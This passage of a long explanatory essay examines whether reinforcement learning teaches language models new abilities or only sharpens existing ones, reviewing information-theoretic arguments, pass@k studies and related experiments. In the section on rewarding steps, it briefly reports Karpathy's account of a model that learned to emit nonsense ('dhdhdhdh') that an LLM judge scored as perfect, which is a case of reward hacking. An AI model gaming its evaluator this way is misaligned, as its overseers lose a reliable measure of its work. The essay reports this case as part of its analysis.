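Leading developers are now spending heavily on the idea that RL will generalise. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described their bet in June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. In his account, they are betting that a model will acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity, if it learns to complete millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments. An environment is a simulated workplace with a built-in check, such as a software project with a missing feature and tests for it. OpenAI's o1 had already encouraged this hope because its accuracy kept rising with more RL compute.

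Patel also gives the optimists' answer to the complaint that models need something like a million times as many examples as people do. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so the important question is how well the finished model learns within a session. If its context (the text it can take into account at once) can hold six months of work, the model may learn a job as a new employee does, without any change to its weights.

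Patel doubts that this will be enough, because a task has to be what he calls "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding task from the same starting point. Checking whether a model has bought the right item online is just as easy, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout without Amazon blocking them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding. Developers can build copies of common websites, and better coding models will make that cheaper. But most human work lacks the quick results and easy repetition that AlphaZero had. Building a business or winning an election, for example, is much harder to simulate, since the result may take years and nobody can rerun it.

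The bet therefore depends on transfer from tasks developers can simulate to tasks they can't. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted in September, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that researchers already see this kind of generalisation from RL. He thought a lasting gap between training environments and the real world was improbable, but named it as the most likely technical reason for AI to disappoint. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected progress to remain limited by whatever models do worst, such as judgement or checking their own work.

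Even if the bet succeeds, that won't show where the abilities came from. Suppose RL on coding makes a model better at legal research. The model may have learned a new general skill, or it may have begun to apply a habit it already had, such as checking its work, much more reliably. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the base model could do on the same legal tasks.

### New mathematics

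A correct proof of something nobody had proved before is better evidence of novelty than a competition score, because the model cannot have copied it. Open problems are therefore a valuable test, including those posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature.

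On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the largest body of claimed results so far. According to The Next Web, they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with computer-checked proofs in the formal language Lean. This check can show that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the result is new. Independent mathematicians have not yet verified the collection, and OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

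If most of them hold up, they will show that the whole system can produce new mathematics, but not which stage of training made this possible, because the system combines pretraining, RL and a great deal of computation on each problem. Even a very unreliable model can be productive if it makes enough attempts and an automatic checker picks out the successes. To separate the contributions, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same problems, checker and number of attempts.

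Byrnes points out that mathematicians can follow such proofs with existing concepts. This is a fair objection to the claim that RL has built a new body of concepts, as it did for AlphaZero. But it sets a high standard for novelty, since most new proofs by people also use existing concepts, and finding the right combination can still take decades. A mathematician may understand every line of a proof that neither she nor the base model could have found.

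## The view that RL teaches little for its cost

RL could create new abilities and still be an inefficient way to train a model. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that pretraining gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much information to learn from per hour of computing as RL does. He measures this information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

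### Ord's count

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and specifying one of them takes about 16 bits. An untrained model can therefore learn at most about 16 bits from each token of its training text. Once it has learned how common each token is, that falls to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can often predict the next token, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

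As a rough check, Ord divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by the 10¹³ or so tokens in its training text, and also gets 3 bits per token. But the result depends heavily on the model. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, does the same calculation for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and gets 0.07 bits per token. That model can't have kept more than about a fortieth of what Ord thinks pretraining offers.

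In RL, the reward for a whole rollout carries at most one bit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore treats 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length, which gives RL less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining provides 3 bits per token, 30,000 times as much. For long tasks with tools, he guesses a million tokens per rollout, based on the limits that the testing organisation METR set for OpenAI's o3, which raises the ratio to three million. The gap in information per hour is even wider, because a model writes a rollout one token at a time but processes a pretraining text all at once.

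Ord warns that these figures are ceilings, and a model may learn much less than the maximum from either kind of training. Developers could also raise RL's ceiling by giving partial credit. The bits differ in value too, because whether a model succeeded is always relevant to the task, while pretraining also covers details that hardly matter, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord accepts that the argument may be much weaker than it first seems, but he thinks a millionfold gap is large enough to have some practical effect. Patel's lower figure for Llama 3, 0.07 bits per token, is still 70,000 times RL's ceiling for a million-token rollout.

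### Information and the pass rate

One bit per rollout is itself a best case. In *bits per sample*, Patel separates two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and in RL a sample is a whole rollout. Long rollouts reduce the first factor. The second depends on the pass rate p, the chance that a rollout succeeds, because a predictable result carries little information. On average, a pass-or-fail mark is worth at most the binary entropy of p:

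H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, each term is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit. At 1%, the terms are about 0.066 and 0.014, which makes 0.08 bits. The last column of this table gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure, without which GRPO learns nothing:

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99.2% |
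| 25% | 0.81 | 90.0% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% |

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, each success provides about 10 bits of information. But the model needs a thousand rollouts, on average, to get one success, and each failure provides almost no information. Patel adds that this makes training erratic, since most batches contain nothing useful and a few produce a sudden large update.

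A better base model therefore makes RL more informative. If more pretraining raises the pass rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1%, each rollout provides seven times as much information. At a pass rate of 50%, each rollout provides 88 times as much as at 0.1%. Patel thinks this explains why RL seems only to bring out abilities that a model already has.

He also claims that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so a model spends most of its training at pass rates where RL teaches it little. Readers objected that the known scaling laws describe prediction loss or error rates, and that raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% may take as much compute as reaching 90%. They also corrected his suggestion that RL is more informative than supervised learning once the pass rate exceeds 50%. A model that sees the right answer can work out whether its own guess was right,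 so being told whether the guess was right can never give it more information than seeing the answer.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows the same dependence on the pass rate in a model that produces video. After 1,000 steps of RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model's accuracy on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose from 2.4% to 2.5%.

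Developers can adjust the pass rate directly. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proposes starting some rollouts partway through an earlier one. The model continues from the beginning of a successful rollout if the problem is hard, and from the beginning of a failed rollout if it is easy, so that about half of the new rollouts succeed.

### One mark for a whole solution

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, objects to how RL uses the little information it gets. In his interview with Patel, he imagines a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets the right answer in three. RL reinforces everything in those three attempts, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". After solving the problem, a person would review the work and decide which parts had been useful, and he thinks language models need some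 equivalent.

Still, he considers RL better than the pure imitation that preceded it. RL doesn't need expert solutions to copy, and it can find solutions that people might never have thought of.

An obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the information in RL, points out that with a reward for every token, the possible information grows with the length of the rollout. Developers therefore choose the one-bit limit when they design the reward. They have good reason to reward only the final answer, because a program can easily check it but can't easily judge half a solution. Karpathy describes a run in which a second language model judged the solutions and the reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored at 100%. The developers could train the judge to reject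 that string, but he expects that the model would then learn another one that fools the judge.

### How small a change is enough

If RL supplies so little information, a model should need very little room to store what it learns. John Schulman and colleagues tested this in 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a matrix of original weights W unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

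W′ = W + γBA

γ is a fixed scale, and B and A are much thinner matrices than W. Their width, called the rank, determines how much information the addition can hold. At rank 1, the addition to a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million adjustable numbers.

In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, the rank-1 version reached the same peak accuracy as a version in which all the weights could change. In SFT on large datasets, though, small additions ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. Schulman and colleagues had expected the RL result because rewards carry few bits. One of their RL runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, and the addition had about ten times that many adjustable numbers. They used Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improved its mathematics, which would have made RL's contribution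 harder to measure. *Tina*, which applied LoRA to RL on a model with 1.5 billion weights, also matched models built on the same base with much more compute.

By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. That is far too little to hold a large body of facts, so Ord's view is well supported as a claim about how much knowledge this kind of RL can add. But it was enough for R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024.

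A large gain from RL may require far less information than the rewards can carry. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The rewards in the RL run could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. On six mathematics benchmarks, some much harder than GSM8K, training the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training all the weights.

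Some of this gain may have been easy to get. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, from another group's tests, so their 76% may partly reflect how they set up the test. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to perform as well, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. One explanation the researchers consider is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

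### Millidge's explanation

Beren Millidge at first accepted reasoning like Ord's, which made the success of RL hard for him to explain. A model that can barely do a task may do it almost perfectly after a few hundred or a few thousand steps of RL. It often improves a lot within ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. In July 2026 he published an explanation, which he calls speculative.

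Millidge first argues that the data can't account for the difference. If the number of bits decided how fast a model learns, SFT on its own successful rollouts should easily beat RL, because every token would be a target. He says it does worse in practice, but gives no figures, and *RL in Name Only?* found that repeated SFT performed about as well as RL. But those rounds of SFT also used the failed rollouts, so both claims could be right if a model learns a good deal from its failures.

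The difference, then, is in the objective. When a model trains on a written solution to the primes exercise, it learns to predict both that 58 + 19 is 77 and whether the author began with "First" or "Let's". Most of the bits concern choices that don't affect the answer, so the updates they cause are noise when it comes to solving the problem. In RL, the only bit is whether the answer was right. Over many rollouts, updates toward whatever goes with success add up, while those from irrelevant differences cancel out. Pretraining also contains information about what the right answer is, but mixed with so much else that the model may hardly learn from it. Morris and colleagues suggest much the same reason for their result.

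Millidge pictures pretraining as a descent into a valley that has smaller valleys inside it. At some point the updates become too noisy for the model to enter any of the smaller valleys, so it moves around above them. If developers then reduce the size of each update, the noise averages out and the loss drops quickly, often within a few thousand steps. RL allows a similar descent, but for one kind of task, so the improvement on that kind of task is much larger.

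Millidge accepts much of Ord's argument. He agrees that RL supplies few bits, and concludes that it works only when the base model is already within a few bits of success, so it could not teach a model a language from scratch. He thinks mid-training has become so important because it raises the pass rate and leaves RL with less to change.

It also explains why older RL systems learned so slowly. An agent that began with random weights had to learn everything from its rewards, and could need millions of hours of play to master a simple Atari game. Larger networks helped little. Millidge compares using them to enlarging a cave that only a trickle of water is filling.

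He uses the same idea to explain why older agents could learn from games they had played long before, while RL on language models can fail if the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, or even if small rounding differences affect the probabilities. Old data makes updates less noisy but pushes them in a slightly wrong direction. Almost any rough direction helps an agent that has just started learning, but a pretrained model is already so finely adjusted that most wrong directions make it worse.

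The weak point in Millidge's explanation is his claim that RL's one bit is all signal. Karpathy's example shows how much noise enters when the algorithm spreads this bit over a whole rollout, and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that the problem gets worse with length. In its model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the only reward comes at the end. The update's signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to p to the power n/2. With p at 90%, going from 20 steps to 100 makes the ratio about 68 times smaller. Because noise averages out only with the square root of the number of rollouts, the developer would need about 4,600 times as many rollouts to compensate. Millidge's explanation is therefore more convincing for a mathematics problem than for a week of office work, unless the model already does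 each step very reliably.

### Learning without new information

A more basic problem with measuring learning in bits is that they count only information from outside, while a model can also improve by working out the consequences of what it already has. AlphaGo Zero did this by search, which added a great deal of computation but no outside information.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes a similar effect in language models. It starts from the premise that training a model on its own samples cannot create information about what people prefer. Yet such training keeps beating methods that learn only from a fixed set of human preferences. The experiment used small models to summarise posts and GPT-4o to judge the summaries. After DPO on the fixed preferences, GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-weight model's summaries to human ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass over the data raised this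 to 52.2%.

For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model on the same preferences, had the language model write 25 new summaries for each post, and applied DPO to the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. This raised the figure to 56.1% with as many updates as the first pass, although nobody had supplied new preferences. The researchers favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The preferences are enough to train the reward model, and the language model can then search for summaries that score well. These are RLHF-style tasks, but the same should apply to mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

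Patel gives further reasons why RL's bits may be worth more than those from pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model what internet text is like, which is only indirectly related to doing useful work. A textbook may explain how to do a task, but it doesn't show how a particular model could notice and correct its own mistakes. However, Patel argues that RL provides such bits only once the model's pass rate is high enough.

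### Where the next unit of compute should go

One of Byrnes's readers had pointed out that the last unit of compute should bring the same benefit in each stage. With P for pretraining compute, R for RL compute and f(P, R) for the resulting performance, this condition is

∂f/∂P = ∂f/∂R

How much the model has learned from each stage in total doesn't enter into it.

Suppose that ten times as much pretraining adds 20 points to a model's score and ten times as much RL adds 5, at any scale. The best split then gives RL one fifth of the compute. If RL had been a million times more efficient all along, the score would be 30 points higher, but the best split would be the same, because ten times as much RL would still add 5 points. In this example, a constant inefficiency in RL, however large, does not affect how the compute should be divided.

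RL may become less efficient as training goes on. If harder tasks need longer rollouts, each unit of compute produces fewer marks, and the return on RL falls faster. Measuring how performance responds to compute can show how much faster, and Ord discusses such measurements in other essays.

Developers' budgets are also some evidence against this view. If RL and other post-training take more than half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, as SemiAnalysis estimates, the companies must expect a good return on that compute. But they could be mistaken or copying each other, or they may be running short of new text for pretraining.

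### Ord's prediction about breadth

Ord accepts that RL has produced impressive results, and he explains them by arguing that it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and early GPT models had abilities that surprised their makers. As developers rely more on RL, he expects fewer such surprises and less improvement on tasks they haven't trained models for.

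Millidge agrees that RL produces uneven abilities, but gives a different reason. He thinks pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because predicting text involves so many different tasks. If so, developers could get broad abilities from RL by training on enough kinds of task, even at one bit per rollout. Patel is less hopeful, because a quick trick that suits one type of problem succeeds more often at first than a careful general method. RL therefore strengthens the trick, and the model tries the general method less and less. He thinks this may be why models can win coding competitions and still leave obvious bugs in a large project.

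Ord's prediction conflicts with the developers' bet that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skill. The prediction would be wrong if a model given RL training only on coding, for example, became much better at unrelated work. Outsiders can rarely check this on the leading models, because they don't know which tasks the developers used for training.

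## Whether RL-trained models solve problems their base models cannot

Researchers can sample open models thousands of times before and after RL. If RL creates abilities, a trained model should solve some problems that its base model fails however often it tries, but if RL only selects among existing abilities, the base model should catch up with enough attempts. Most studies therefore compare the two models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with k in the hundreds or thousands.

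### Where the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the comparison that most later work responds to. For mathematics, they compared five base models with RL versions that other groups had released. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a mathematical version of the 7-billion model, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. Models usually got 128 attempts at each problem, and 1,024 on the two small competition sets. The researchers also tested coding models and a model that reads images, although these had been through some post-training before RL.

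With one attempt per problem, the RL versions scored higher, by nearly 30 points for the strongest models on AIME 2024. But the base models improved faster with more attempts and overtook the RL versions somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on coding and image tasks.

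Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model had solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

They also measured perplexity, as further evidence that the base model could already produce the RL version's solutions. Perplexity is e raised to the average next-token loss, so it is low when a model predicts a text well. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was about the same for the RL version's answers as for the more typical of its own. But because perplexity depends on an average, it can hide a rare step. If a 1,000-token answer contains one token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million,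 that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model with six algorithms on competition problems, then tested it on 821 new problems of the same kind and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
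|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The best pass@1 on the new problems, 28.1, is 41 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues treat this gap as the improvement that better selection alone could bring. The table also weakens their claim that base models consistently do better at large k. At 256 attempts, three of the six RL versions slightly outperform the base model on the new problems, and all six do on MATH500. These leads amount to a handful of problems, so it is fairer to call the base and RL models tied.

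Longer training lowered pass@256 on new problems, from 68.3 at step 150 of the GRPO run to 63.9 at step 450. Over the same steps, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 on the training problems but only from 25.1 to 28.3 on the new ones. Pass@256 fell partly because an RL-trained model writes less varied answers. But when the researchers raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's variety, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

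Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the enormous number of texts a model could write. Almost any text far from what the base model tends to write is nonsense and earns no reward, so RL mostly reinforces solutions the base model was already likely to produce. They don't claim this holds for every kind of RL, and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

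### Longer training on more kinds of task

The work by Liu and colleagues that Byrnes tried to explain is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers claim that their trained models can succeed where the base model fails at every attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team suspected earlier experiments had trained on a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. The team also acknowledged that pass@k sometimes fell.

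The base model in ProRL's comparison had already been trained beyond pretraining. It was a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it had learned to write long chains of thought before ProRL's training began. To keep the model improving over a long run, ProRL skipped problems whose rollouts all got the same reward, and penalised drift from a reference copy of the model that was replaced from time to time.

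Byrnes notes that ProRL's graphs stop at 256 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the released models with up to 16,384. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this study, so it is hardly a hostile one. The results depended on the task, especially in Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks:

- ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts on one-dimensional pattern puzzles, on a planning task called boxnet, and on colouring graphs of 20 points so that linked points differ.
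- On nine other tasks, the starting model caught up completely. In a hard version of graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- The starting model overtook ProRL at counting animals' legs, at working out family relationships and on a task involving powers of numbers. In leg counting, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

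Across all benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics, compared with 62 of the 175 losses. This supports the ProRL team's suspicion that RL adds more in fields the starting model knows less well, although losses exceeded gains there too. Four larger RL-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, each gained between 8 and 28 questions and lost between 23 and 86.

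Some of this turnover must be luck. If two identical models solve a question once in n attempts on average, and each gets n attempts, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them solves it. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 48 and 175.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model may therefore catch up with an RL-trained model at large k partly by guessing rather than by reasoning.

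Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It is calculated in the same way as pass@k, but with fewer successes. Because there were so many chains of thought to grade, the researchers used a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model graded each chain several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the grades to be favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

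They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with its DAPO-trained version. On pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained version and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value tested, up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon reached sound solutions. There was no advantage on Minerva, which contains many physics questions unlike those in the RL training.

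Even on AIME, the base model might catch up with the RL-trained model if given more attempts. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly in 2% of its attempts, but only a tenth of those correct attempts have sound reasoning. Its pass@256 on this problem is 99%, while its CoT-Pass@256 is 40%. With 1,024 attempts, its CoT-Pass@K rises to 87%. In this example, the base model needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same score on CoT-Pass@K as on pass@K, so a test that stops at 1,024 could end before it catches up.

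Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one correct chain of thought. On AIME 2024, they found a correct chain of thought for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. They also found the same crossing curves in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. So although guessing is a serious problem for AIME scores at large k, it can't explain the whole pattern.

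Chains of thought are also hard to judge. One of the base-model answers that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about 900 residents who own various items, where the right answer is 73. The model set up a usable equation but added incorrectly twice, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both totals were 100 too low, so the errors cancelled when it subtracted one from the other, and it reached 73. A lenient grader would accept this answer because the method is sound, but a strict one would reject it because of the arithmetic.

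Wen and colleagues also argue that RL should improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose one chain of thought in five is sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group of rollouts, GRPO gives sound chains an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning overall. But an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. When the researchers reproduced a DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training questions almost perfectly after 180 steps, but the reasoning behind many of those answers was still flawed.

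### Twenty correct steps in a row

Byrnes's explanation of ProRL doesn't depend on guessing at all. If a solution needs n steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole solution succeeds with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Success at all twenty | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 0% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.9% |
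| 70% | 0.08% | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | about 100% |

A smaller change than Byrnes's, from 10% to 95%, can also look dramatic. Raising the success rate on each step from 60% to 80% takes pass@256 from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

A general habit could have the same effect. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, but reliably notices its mistakes and retries each failed step once, its success rate per step becomes 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Its chance of completing all twenty steps rises from 0.08% to 15%. The checking and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues studied could in this way help a model solve problems that previously seemed out of reach.

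Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four kinds of symbolic calculation that they invented so that a model could not have seen the exact tasks in pretraining. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7 and the model adds movements along a line. For example, 3 forward and 33 back make 30 back, which the model must write as "BACK (ec)". They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations.

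Before RL, the models failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The researchers also gave the models each operation separately, with the correct result of the previous one. The product of the success rates on these separate operations correlated with success on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96. So RL on single steps made longer problems solvable, although the models had never received a reward for solving one.

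RL also made the models worse at some operations. Llama and Gemma lost accuracy on several they had previously done well, while Qwen lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to RL's objective of maximising average reward, which can lower accuracy on some problems while raising it more on others.

Wang and colleagues conclude that RL created a new capability, because they define capability as the ability to solve the whole problem. Byrnes would say that RL improved steps the model could already take. Both descriptions fit the experiment, and the choice between them depends partly on how many attempts a model is allowed before a problem counts as one it cannot solve. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time, so that it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Such a model has a 73% chance of failing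 all of 128 attempts, so they would usually count the problem as one it could not solve. With 1,024 attempts, it would solve the problem 92% of the time, and Yue and colleagues would count the ability as already present.

Byrnes's own figures, a 10% chance of success at each of twenty steps, are a harder case. No practical amount of sampling would reveal the ability, so the base model alone would be useless to someone who needed the problem solved. It seems reasonable to call the finished skill new while crediting pretraining with its parts. Similarly, people say that a child who can add two digits cannot do long addition until she can carry out the whole procedure.

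### Problems at the edge of a model's reach

Yue and colleagues' aggregate curves can't show that RL adds nothing, because a fall in total pass@k can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Ordinary RL made a fair number of them solvable, both in mathematics similar to the training set and on a separate benchmark. As training went on, however, the model became unable to solve more and more problems that it had previously been able to solve, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers restricted the updates to the hardest group of training problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

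*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the losses mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves. Performance can't fall much on problems that it never solves. The losses seem to occur because RL draws a limited number of rollouts, so training may push the model toward a common wrong approach before a rare correct one is sampled and rewarded.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed their training around problems at this edge. In each of three rounds, they sampled the current model up to 256 times on every training problem. They picked ten problems it solved only after many attempts and ten it never solved, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to all twenty. Then they ran GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every rollout in most groups would fail.

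They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The trained versions solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Gains therefore outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas ProRL had lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

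This is good evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model solves at large k, but weaker evidence that RL can. The teacher's solutions introduced outside reasoning, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation raises pass@k. Cai and colleagues compared the starting model, ordinary RL and their full method, but did not test a model that received the teacher's solutions without the RL, so they can't separate the effect of the solutions from that of RL.

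Their starting scores also look strangely low. One of the five models is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to grade chains of thought, yet it solved none of AIME 2024 in one attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500. The prompt or the limit on answer length may have lowered its scores. If so, some of the "new" solutions could come from the model learning to finish its answer in the required form.

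### What pass@k can decide

Any cutoff on the number of attempts used to decide what a model can and cannot solve is arbitrary. Yue and colleagues concede that even sampling tokens at random would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts. In practice, "cannot" means that the success rate is too low to detect. If a model fails n times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.02% for 16,384.

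Critics also object that using a model this way is impractical. At 10,000 tokens each, 1,024 attempts would take about 10 million tokens for one problem, and the user would still have to find the right answer among the wrong ones. This is a good reason to prefer an RL-trained model for most work, but a weaker objection to using pass@k to find out where an ability came from, as Yue and colleagues did. When an automatic checker can pick out the successes, as Lean does for formal proofs, pass@k also measures how often a developer could get a correct answer from k attempts.

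The comparison is more conclusive when the base model solves a problem than when it fails. If it produces even one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, RL did not make the problem solvable, though it may have made success much more likely. If every attempt fails, the base model may be unable to produce a necessary step, or it may be able to produce each step but too unreliably to combine them into a solution.

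Testing each step separately, as Wang and colleagues did, can help distinguish these cases. Researchers could give ProRL's starting model partly solved boxnet puzzles and ask it only for the next move. If it could usually find a correct one, RL would mainly have made the model more reliable at stringing together moves it could already find. If it kept failing at the same point however many times it tried, RL would probably have added an ability the starting model lacked.

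## What RL changes in the text a model produces

Pass@k scores each answer only as right or wrong. Researchers can also compare a base model and its RL-trained version at each token of an answer, find where they would write different things, and test which differences matter.

### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an RL-trained model choose a few of the tokens in a base model's answers. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights. They trained the RL model from it with GRPO and no SFT, and tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

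Their replacement decoder writes an answer as follows:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far, and each computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The decoder compares the two models' most probable tokens.
3. If these are the same, the base model samples the next token from its own probabilities, as usual.
4. If they differ, the decoder writes the RL model's most probable token.
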